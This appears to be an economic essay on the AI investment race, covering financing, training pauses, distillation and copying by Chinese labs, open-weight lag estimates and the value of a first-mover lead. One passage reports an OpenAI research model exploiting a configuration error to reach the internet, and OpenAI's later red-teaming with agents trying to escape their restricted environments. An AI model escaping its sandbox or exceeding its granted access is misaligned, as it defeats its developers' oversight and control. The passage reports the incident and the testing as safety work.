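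Belief in a lasting prize, the motive that critics of race framing usually have in mind, is hard to observe. Fitzgerald counted how often executives mentioned superintelligence on the October earnings calls and found no mentions at Amazon or Google. But executives choose their words for analysts and may talk differently in private. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, think the large companies are all making the same bet because they expect only a few to dominate the market. *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes their analysis, which includes a model of how such competition can lead companies to overcommit.

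A company may race to be one of a few survivors rather than to be first. It could expect rivals to match each of its models within months and still believe that it would lose its place in the market for good if it dropped out. Amodei seems close to this view. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the leading American labs seldom get more than a few months ahead of one another. Yet according to Wachter and Wachter, Anthropic, which he heads, has committed to five gigawatts' worth of Amazon's Trainium chips, which is as much electricity as several large power stations produce.

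Wachter and Wachter try to infer companies' beliefs from their spending. Assuming that companies invest only what they expect to earn back, they calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the investment projected for 2027. This is a useful measure of how optimistic the companies would have to be, but it can't show whether talk of a race has made them spend too much, because the calculation assumes they haven't. Board minutes would be better evidence, especially if they recorded how long directors expected a lead to last and what they would do if it were shorter.

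### How investors finance the spending

Until recently the largest companies could pay for nearly all of this out of profits, but that has become harder. Over the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had a combined free cash flow (the cash left from operations after capital expenditure) of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow.

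Borrowing fills part of the gap. Alphabet's long-term debt was about $98 billion at the end of June, more than four times as much as a year before (Shontell, 2026, *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*). By some estimates, AI-related companies owe more than $200 billion to private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. These funds often lend to smaller cloud companies or to special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to own particular assets. Meta is using outside money for data centres in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It has agreed to invest 20% of the cost, about $8 billion, and will rent the buildings once they open in 2028 and 2029.

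Sharing the risk this way makes building easier to justify. Suppose lenders bore half of the $60 billion loss in the earlier example. A company that expected to be six months behind if it waited would then need only a 60% chance of strong demand instead of 75%, although the total loss if demand failed would be just as large. Lenders should charge more for that risk, but they can do so only if they understand the deals, and the BIS warns that companies disclose the terms poorly and may have pledged the same asset to several lenders.

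Some suppliers also fund their own customers, a practice known as circular financing. A simple version works like this:

1. A cloud company buys $10 billion of a lab's shares.
2. The lab agrees to rent computing power from the cloud company for several years.
3. The lab pays the rent with the $10 billion.
4. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and orders more chips to meet the demand.

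The cloud company has in effect sold computing power in exchange for shares in the lab. This can be a sensible investment, because a supplier may know a customer's prospects better than a bank does, and car and aircraft manufacturers have long lent money to their buyers. If the lab attracts enough paying customers, it can keep renting without help. If it doesn't, the cloud company loses a customer and the value of its shares in the lab at the same time, and is left with extra chips it bought to serve the lab.

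Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Wachter and Wachter expect Amazon's capital expenditure to reach $285 billion in 2027, partly because of Anthropic's Trainium commitment. A lab's optimism about its own future can therefore increase the spending of a company that has made no forecast about who will win. Anthropic's orders do have real demand behind them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that by September the company had been profitable for two quarters in a row, although Shontell reports later figures suggesting that its growth may have flattened.

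Lenders and shareholders depend on different outcomes. Someone who lends against a data centre needs a tenant who pays the rent and doesn't much mind which lab that is, while a shareholder in a lab needs that lab to keep charging more than its costs after rivals have caught up. Anthropic has told investors that its potential market is worth $30 trillion, but the size of a market doesn't determine how much of it one lab can keep.

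Chris Wood, who heads equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, thinks the boom will most likely destroy a massive amount of American capital, because cheap Chinese models will commoditise the technology. Porat told Shontell that it was "illogical" to think Alphabet could be short of capacity but unable to earn a return on it. Her reply is good evidence of demand at today's prices, but it doesn't show what customers will pay once every company's new data centres are open. Still, Wood's reason applies mainly to companies that sell access to models. Cheap models also need chips, which Alphabet rents out, so if it lost money on its models, it could make some of it back on its cloud business.

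### Decisions to slow down

Labs would be very reluctant to stop training if they thought every week might decide the outcome, but OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September 2026, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before it resumed training on 1 October.

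The suspension lasted eleven days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). That is about an eighth of a three-month lead, so OpenAI probably kept its position despite the lost time. It also had a selfish reason to stop, since a model that escapes its restrictions could harm OpenAI before it harmed any competitor. The episode shows that a lab will slow down briefly when it has just seen its own safeguards fail, but it is weaker evidence of how a lab would respond to a danger that hadn't yet appeared.

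Anthropic's decision is a better test of that. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The main reasons he gave were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). He added that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

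Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" and compared it with the usual leads, which are a few months over other American labs and at most 6–12 months over Chinese ones. On those figures, Anthropic gave up nearly half of a three-month lead over other American labs, or between 12% and 23% of its lead over Chinese ones. If a company believed the first to arrive would win everything, it would need a very good reason to give up that much of its lead.

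Securing the weights may be a reason to delay even for a company that cares only about staying ahead, because theft would end its lead over the thief. Suppose the lead is six months and the six weeks of work would prevent a theft that otherwise had a 23% chance of happening. The delay would then save, on average, as much lead time as it used up. So Anthropic's decision doesn't necessarily sacrifice competitive position for safety, and the threat of copying can be a reason to slow down as well as to hurry.

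Others doubt that the delay set Anthropic back much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and might be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied in effect that moving so many researchers is a significant setback whatever the computers are doing. Outsiders could partly settle this by comparing the gap between Anthropic's next two models with earlier gaps.

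Karpf distrusts Amodei's wider campaign for a slowdown because Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which opened the campaign in September, warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. A slowdown that binds every lab would suit the leader because it would keep the leader ahead. But a delay at Anthropic alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so Karpf's suspicion fits the campaign better than the six-week delay.

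Amodei still thinks in terms of a race with authoritarian states. He rejects a full stop to AI development, partly because he believes these states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants legislation to set the pace for all American labs. He also admits to a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since leading gives the company more influence over other labs' safety practices but also pushes the whole field to go faster.

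Pausing training does little to reduce spending, because the chips have already been bought. Servers that cost $10 billion and last six years lose about $190 million of their value in six weeks, whether or not anyone trains a model on them, and a lab can use them to serve customers during a pause. A six-week delay at one lab is also much smaller than the "serious 'pacing'" of the whole market that Fitzgerald says could keep the four companies' spending below $1 trillion next year.

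## How followers copy AI capabilities, and how quickly

A six-week delay is serious for a lab whose rivals are two months behind, but trivial for one whose rivals are five years behind. Followers can catch up in several ways, and the leader can prevent only some of them:

- Imitation means learning from what the leader publishes, sells or gives away, and building a version of one's own.
- Independent rediscovery means reaching the same result through one's own research, without needing the leader's example.
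- Theft means taking something the leader kept secret, such as its weights or code.

Secrecy slows imitation and good security prevents theft, but neither stops rivals from discovering the same methods independently. A lab that spends heavily on guarding its methods gains little if its rivals are about to find them anyway. These rivals pay for their own research, so they aren't expropriating the lab's work, but the lab still loses its lead, as it would if they had copied its methods.

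### Papers, weights and people

Published research is the most open channel for copying. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Arbel and Tokson recount how OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Researchers may try dozens of designs before they publish one, and followers then need to build only the one that worked. Leading American labs have since become more secretive. For example, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and most details of its training.

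A follower that downloads an open-weight model has a working copy the same day and can train it further. DeepSeek made some of its smaller R1 models by training Meta's Llama models further. But a follower can't learn from the weights how to make the next model. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the information about its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

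American companies copy Chinese work too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for its customer-service agent. Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques after R1 came out.

Researchers also take what they know to new employers. They can't legally take confidential documents, and in 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing trade secrets. But researchers still remember which experiments failed. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and their company released its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

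A follower that stole the leader's weights would have an exact copy of the model without having to train it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a disk that costs less than a phone. The follower would still need enough chips to run the model and would have to learn how to improve it. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta had offered it to approved researchers. Arbel and Tokson consider AI models easier targets than nuclear secrets, because private companies keep them in networked data centres. They know of at least one breach in which someone stole a major AI company's proprietary data.

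### From o1 to R1

A follower can also gain a great deal just from learning that something works. Suppose a line of research costs $50 million, has a 10% chance of success and would be worth $300 million if it succeeded. The expected return is $30 million, so a sensible lab doesn't pursue it. If a rival then announces success without revealing its method, and the lab raises its estimate of its own chances to 60%, the expected return becomes $180 million.

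Researchers had long speculated that reasoning at length would improve models' answers. When OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, it kept the training method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning, but everyone could see that the approach worked. DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, it released R1 with its weights and a description of the method.

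DeepSeek gave an existing model problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could check. The model made several attempts at each, and training made the successful attempts more likely. Over time it learned to reason at greater length and to check its own work. Until OpenAI released o1, the American lead had rested largely on chips, data and money. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 narrowed that lead and also moved the competition towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate.

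DeepSeek may also have copied OpenAI's outputs. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. Either that text or deliberate copying could explain why DeepSeek's earlier V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT.

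The case is good evidence that a follower can match a new kind of model within months. It is a poor guide to the cost, because the often-quoted figure of about $6 million covers only one training run of the underlying V3 model, not earlier research or failed experiments.

### How distillation works

In distillation, developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). They usually go through these steps:

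1. They write or collect many questions about the skills they want the student to have.
2. The teacher answers the questions, and the developers discard bad answers, such as programs that don't run.
3. They train the student to produce the remaining answers, in the same way as a model learns to predict any other text.

How much the student learns from each answer depends on what the developers can see. Given the text "The capital of Australia is", for example, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it produces one.

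| Next word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| **Canberra** | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| **Sydney** | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| **Anything else** | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Developers who hold the teacher's weights can see all its probabilities. They can train the student to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

*D* = the sum, over all possible tokens *v*, of *p*(*v*) × log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

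Here *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* is the student's. With the numbers in the table and natural logarithms, *D* is about 0.37. It would be zero if the student matched the teacher exactly.

Someone who buys a closed model's answers usually sees only the text. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the student's error is −log *q*(Canberra), or about 0.69, and training reduces it by making "Canberra" more likely. That one answer doesn't show that the teacher gave Sydney the second-highest probability. If the student's developers collected thousands of answers to the same question, "Sydney" would appear in about 8% of them, and the average error would equal *D* plus a constant that the student can't change. The student can therefore learn the same thing from text alone, but it needs many more answers.

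Developers can also use the teacher as a grader. The student might write eight answers to a question, and the teacher marks each one out of ten. If the average mark is 5, training makes an answer that scored 8 more likely and one that scored 3 less likely. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it can overtake the teacher at tasks where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write. It can also learn to exploit the teacher's weaknesses as a grader, for example by writing longer answers if those get higher marks.

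### What a student learns from its teacher

The first well-known attempts to copy ChatGPT gave distillation a mixed reputation. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to train Alpaca, a small model based on Meta's LLaMA, on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Later that year Gudibande and colleagues tested similar models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters were impressed at first, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style. On tasks that the training examples didn't cover, they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

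DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that reasoning transfers much better than those results suggested. DeepSeek trained a smaller model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, on examples generated by R1, and it solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics contest. When they trained the same model by trial and error instead, without R1's examples, it solved 47%.

These findings make sense if a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining and distillation mainly changes how it uses that knowledge. Step-by-step reasoning, programming and the use of software tools would then transfer well, while obscure facts and performance on unfamiliar tasks would transfer badly. The models trained by distillation in 2023 were small and weakly pretrained. Chinese labs now pretrain large models on trillions of tokens, so the 2023 results are a poor guide to how much these labs can gain by distilling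 a stronger model.

A follower also can't copy everything that makes a leader's model good. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A follower can collect the trained model's answers, but to keep up with the training itself, it needs its own users.

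### The evidence about Chinese labs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

| Lab | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek** | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored subjects |
| **Moonshot AI** | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, programming, computer vision |
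| **MiniMax** | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, tool use |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and used it as a grader. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic has reasons to stress the threat, since it competes with these labs and advocates tighter chip export controls. But OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month, and Google reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. By October, Anthropic had attributed such campaigns to seven Chinese labs, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

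The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the labs gained. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. That is far too little to replace pretraining but a lot for the later stages of training, where a few thousand good examples can matter. DeepSeek's share would be only 300 million tokens. Unless DeepSeek collected much more elsewhere, Claude's answers are unlikely to be the main reason for its progress.

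Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In November 2024, two months after o1 appeared, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of its answers. They translated these with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters found that Chinese military researchers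 were also using American models' outputs.

These documents are stronger evidence than a competitor's accusation because the researchers were describing their own work. They show that the practice is common, but not how much of China's progress it accounts for. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, also crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security, which wants the US government to punish the labs, concedes that the benefit of any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

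The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A lab that did nothing but copy answers would have trouble overtaking the developer whose model it copied, though it might not if it spent the time it saved on its own research.

### The law and the official response

Nobody has settled whether this kind of copying is illegal. Distillation itself is legal and common, and labs regularly use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of outputs to build competing models, but a breach of contract is hard to pursue against a company in China. Copyright is of little use to the labs, because American law doesn't protect text without a human author.

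Just Security considers two criminal charges, theft of trade secrets and unauthorised access to computers. It is unclear whether answers that a company sells to the public can be trade secrets. The unauthorised access charge may fit better where a lab used false accounts. With either charge, American courts would struggle to reach defendants who stay in China.

The accused Chinese labs can also point out that American labs trained their models on other people's writing without asking. After Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk said that Anthropic was guilty of stealing training data. Just Security replies that the Chinese labs used fraud to get around access restrictions, that copyright owners can sue American labs in American courts, and that the US government has its own interest in keeping these capabilities from China's military. These points make a good case against using false accounts,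 but a much weaker one against learning from someone else's text, which both sides have done.

The US government has become steadily more confrontational. In an April memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based groups of extracting capabilities from American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific.

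On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu in a joint warning. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models since 2024. The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In its reply, the ministry didn't address the alleged use of false accounts, the strongest part of the American complaint.

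### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each major open-weight model lagged behind closed models. The lag runs from the date the first closed model with an equal or better score on a combined index of tests went on sale to the date the open-weight model's weights became public. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, had matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days.

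Raschka also gives a current figure of 93 days, which adds the 29 days since Kimi's release and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for a company that wants to know how long its lead lasted, and the 93-day figure is more useful to someone choosing an open-weight model today. Neither figure covers Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 to Kimi's 337 and which no open-weight model had yet matched.

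Epoch AI compares models on a broad index of capability. Mozilla instead used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and found that closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. The length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so open models lag by a little over four months.

Researchers have studied cybersecurity separately because of the danger of misuse. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack. In October, Epoch AI researcher Alexander Barry combined the results of many cybersecurity tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on nine public benchmarks with those on eight private ones,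 whose questions developers can't see.

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
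| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

DeepSeek's own estimate falls within this range. In its V4 technical report, quoted by Lawfare, the company put the model about three to six months behind the frontier.

### Why the true lead may be longer or shorter

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that the shorter estimates understate how far behind followers are. Developers can train on questions that resemble a public test, or accidentally on the test itself. A student model trained to copy a teacher model's answers may also do well on the kinds of questions its developers thought to ask, but worse on others.

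Long tasks may reveal weaknesses that short ones miss. In AISI's study, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the long-task result as weaker evidence because it had fewer long tests. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

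Unreleased models complicate every estimate of the lag. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January, uses it privately and sells it from April. If a follower releases an equally good model in July, the lag appears to be three months, but the leader has had the capability for six. Raschka acknowledges that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This may be one reason Amodei's estimate of Anthropic's lead over Chinese labs, at most 6–12 months, is longer than Raschka's figure. Followers also delay some releases. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on the market before it published the weights, so the date the weights come out doesn't always show when a follower caught up.

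Keeping a model private also stops outsiders from collecting its answers, but this protects the leader only if no competitor sells something similar. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and they used it to repair software. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 to the public that month, and AISI found that both models were unusually large advances in cybersecurity. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) were warning in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model could also build complete attacks.

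Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, estimate a lag of five months, which is shorter than Barry's six to seven. The estimates needn't conflict, because a follower can acquire one alarming skill before it matches the leader across a range of tests. The delay still gave defenders useful time, and Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers could get models like GLM-5.3.

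The gap between open and closed models is also the wrong measure for a company whose main competitors are closed. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index in late October. Anthropic and OpenAI were both months ahead of the best open-weight model, but neither led the other on that index.

### Technologies that resist copying

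Some technologies have kept their leaders ahead for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The first American stealth fighter flew in 1981. Serbian forces shot one down in 1999, which left wreckage for other countries to study, but China's first stealth fighter didn't fly until 2011. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype but had not yet made working chips with it.

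Followers knew that both technologies were possible, and they had hardware to examine or people who had built it. But they lacked the factories, the specialised suppliers and the practical skill engineers gain from making the same part thousands of times. Copying a downloaded model requires none of these, because every copy of its weights is exact.

Computing capacity is hard to copy, more like lithography than software. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China's shortage of computing capacity affects what its labs can build. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek delayed V4 after it failed to train the model on Huawei's chips, and a Chinese technology blogger attributed V4's inability to handle images to a lack of computing power and cash.

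A follower can match an older model with far less computing than the leader used. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, or eleven times as many. The two models scored 148 and 150 on Epoch AI's index, a difference well within the margin of error. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and some of the saving must have come from general improvements in efficiency rather than from copying. Still, the comparison suggests that a chip shortage hinders a follower less in matching an older model than in reaching that level first or serving as many customers as the leader.

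### Whether a faster leader speeds up its followers

Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader who speeds up may also speed up its followers, because every advance gives them something new to copy. In one small example, MiniMax switched to Anthropic's latest model within a day.

Suppose the leader gains *v* points of capability a month. Each month, the follower gains *u* points from its own research and closes a fraction *c* of the remaining gap by copying. The gap settles at (*v* − *u*)/*c* points, where copying makes up the whole difference in speed. From then on, the follower stays (1 − *u*/*v*)/*c* months behind. The table shows the result if *u* is 1 and *c* is 0.25.

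| Leader's speed (points a month) | Follower's eventual speed | Gap in capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 4 points | 2 months |
| **4** | 4 | 12 points | 3 months |
| **10** | 10 | 36 points | 3.6 months |

When the leader moves five times as fast, so does the follower. The lag between them rises from 2 months to 3.6, and it can never exceed 1/*c*, or four months, however fast the leader moves. But the gap in capability becomes nine times as large. Racing ahead therefore does little for a lab that wants to be the only one with its product for longer, and much more for a government that cares how far its systems outperform an enemy's on a given day.

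A leader that wants more time would do better to make copying harder. At the original speed, halving *c* would double the lag from two months to four. A lab could make copying harder by publishing less, protecting its weights or keeping its best models private, although private models bring in no revenue from customers.

The calculation assumes that the follower always copies the same share of the gap. It might copy less if an advance required chips it didn't have, or more if falling behind persuaded its government to help. The evidence so far loosely fits a limited lag. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag has risen from three months to four, while the leading models have improved enormously. It would be a better test if American labs managed to stop Chinese labs from distilling their models. If the lag then grew by several months, that would support the US official who blamed distillation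 for the narrowing gap. If it barely changed, Chinese labs must have been relying mainly on published work and their own research.

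## What copying does to the value of being first

Being a few months ahead in AI can be worth billions of dollars or almost nothing, depending on how much more the leader earns while ahead, how much of that income it keeps after rivals catch up, and how much it spent to get ahead. Economists have studied these questions since the 1960s, mostly in older industries. They call the share of an innovation's value that the innovator keeps as profit "appropriability". Low appropriability is easy to confuse with expropriation, in which a follower takes the value without paying, and with commoditisation, in which competition between interchangeable products removes the profit.

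A model that does companies' accounts might save its customers $10 billion a year. If its developer makes $1 billion and nobody copies the model, appropriability is only 10% because customers keep most of the benefit, not because anyone has expropriated the developer's work. If a foreign government steals the weights for use in its own offices, it has expropriated that work, but the model still isn't a commodity, because everyone else can buy it from only one company.

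Suppose three labs independently develop equally good accounting models. Competition removes most of their profit, so the models are commodities even though no lab copied another. One of the labs could still do very well if it also owned the software that most companies use to file their accounts, because cheap AI would make that software more useful and the lab could charge more for it.

Arbel and Tokson wrote of an "expropriable" benefit, but the commoditisation they had in mind doesn't require anyone to take a lab's work.

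### Why inventors keep only part of the value

The economist Kenneth Arrow set out the basic problem with selling knowledge in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Information is costly to produce but costs almost nothing to reproduce, so a single buyer can end the inventor's monopoly. Buyers also can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Patents help only partly, because using an invention reveals something about it and employees take what they know to new jobs. Inventors can instead keep the information for their own use, but other people might have made better use of it.

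A lab that sells access to a model is in a somewhat better position, because its customers see the model's answers but not its weights. But through distillation, a customer can use millions of those answers to train a competing model, much like Arrow's buyer.

Arrow concluded that companies would invest too little in invention, the opposite of what Arbel and Tokson fear. Easy copying can lead to too little investment or too much, depending on what companies expect. Suppose an invention would cost $4 billion, be worth $10 billion to society, and bring its inventor $3 billion before copies appeared. A company that foresees the copying won't invest, and society misses a net gain of $6 billion. A company that expects a lasting monopoly worth $9 billion will invest and lose $1 billion, while everyone else gains $7 billion. So race framing could lead a company to over-invest and still leave society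 better off, at least if only one company makes the mistake.

Copying is usually harder than Arrow's argument suggests. In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. In about one case in seven, imitating a product cost at least as much as inventing it.

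AI looks much cheaper to copy. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, while DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, for just over $5 million, or about 5% as much. But that 5% covers only training, so it isn't comparable with the 65% from Mansfield's team, who counted everything from research to the start of production and sales. DeepSeek also released V3 later than GPT-4, by 21 months. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, any competent lab could have trained a model like GPT-4 for about $16 million by the time V3 came out.

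An innovator can also lose to a competitor that has more of the assets needed to sell the product, such as factories, sales staff and service engineers. In 1986 David Teece called these complementary assets. One of his examples was the British company EMI, which invented the CT scanner and began selling it in the early 1970s. By the time EMI's Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the company had lost its lead to American competitors, including General Electric, which already sold and serviced X-ray machines in hospitals. EMI soon left the scanner business.

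In AI, the complementary assets are mainly computing capacity, customers and distribution. Google had all three when its researchers invented the transformer, and OpenAI still overtook it. But these assets helped Google recover, and by late 2024 its best model ranked second only to OpenAI's on a leading public comparison.

### How often the first company wins

In 1993 Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis challenged the common belief that the first company to enter a market usually keeps its lead. Earlier studies had surveyed companies that were still in business, which left out pioneers that had failed. Golder and Tellis used historical records to trace 50 product categories. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that pioneers led only 11% of the categories. The companies that led during a market's early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and only 8% of them had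 failed.

These findings are a good reason to doubt that being first secures a market. They are a weaker guide to the value of a few months' lead, because many pioneers in the study were years too early, while AI labs compete in a market that already has hundreds of millions of customers.

OpenAI looks more like an early leader than a pioneer. Meta had put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online three months before ChatGPT, but few people remember it. Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence* that by the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI models, Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's technology, had another 30%, and Google had 7%. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, yet OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than any of them. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in February 2026. OpenAI's popularity has therefore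 lasted much longer than its technical lead, though one successful company can't show how often this happens.

### Calculating the value of a lead

If being ahead earns a company an extra profit of π each month and the lead lasts *T* months, the lead is worth π × *T*, ignoring interest.

Suppose a lab spends $9 billion to get ahead and then earns an extra $1 billion a month. It gains $3 billion if the lead lasts 12 months, but loses $6 billion if it lasts only 3. If the lab earns an extra $3 billion a month, it breaks even after 3 months. A short lead can therefore pay if the market is large enough. (The $9 billion should include only what leading costs over and above following, since a follower has to spend money too.)

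Profit that arrives later is worth less, because the company could have earned interest on the money in the meantime. With a monthly interest rate of *r*, the value of the lead becomes:

*V* = π(1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*

The table uses an interest rate of 1% a month and gives amounts in billions of dollars.

| Extra monthly profit | Length of lead | Value of lead | Gain or loss after spending 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
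| **1** | 3 months | 3.0 | −6.0 |
| **3** | 3 months | 8.9 | −0.1 |
| **1** | 12 months | 11.3 | +2.3 |
| **1** | 5 years | 45.1 | +36.1 |
| **1** | Permanent | 100 | +91 |

Interest makes little difference to a short lead, but it means that even a permanent one is worth only $100 billion here.

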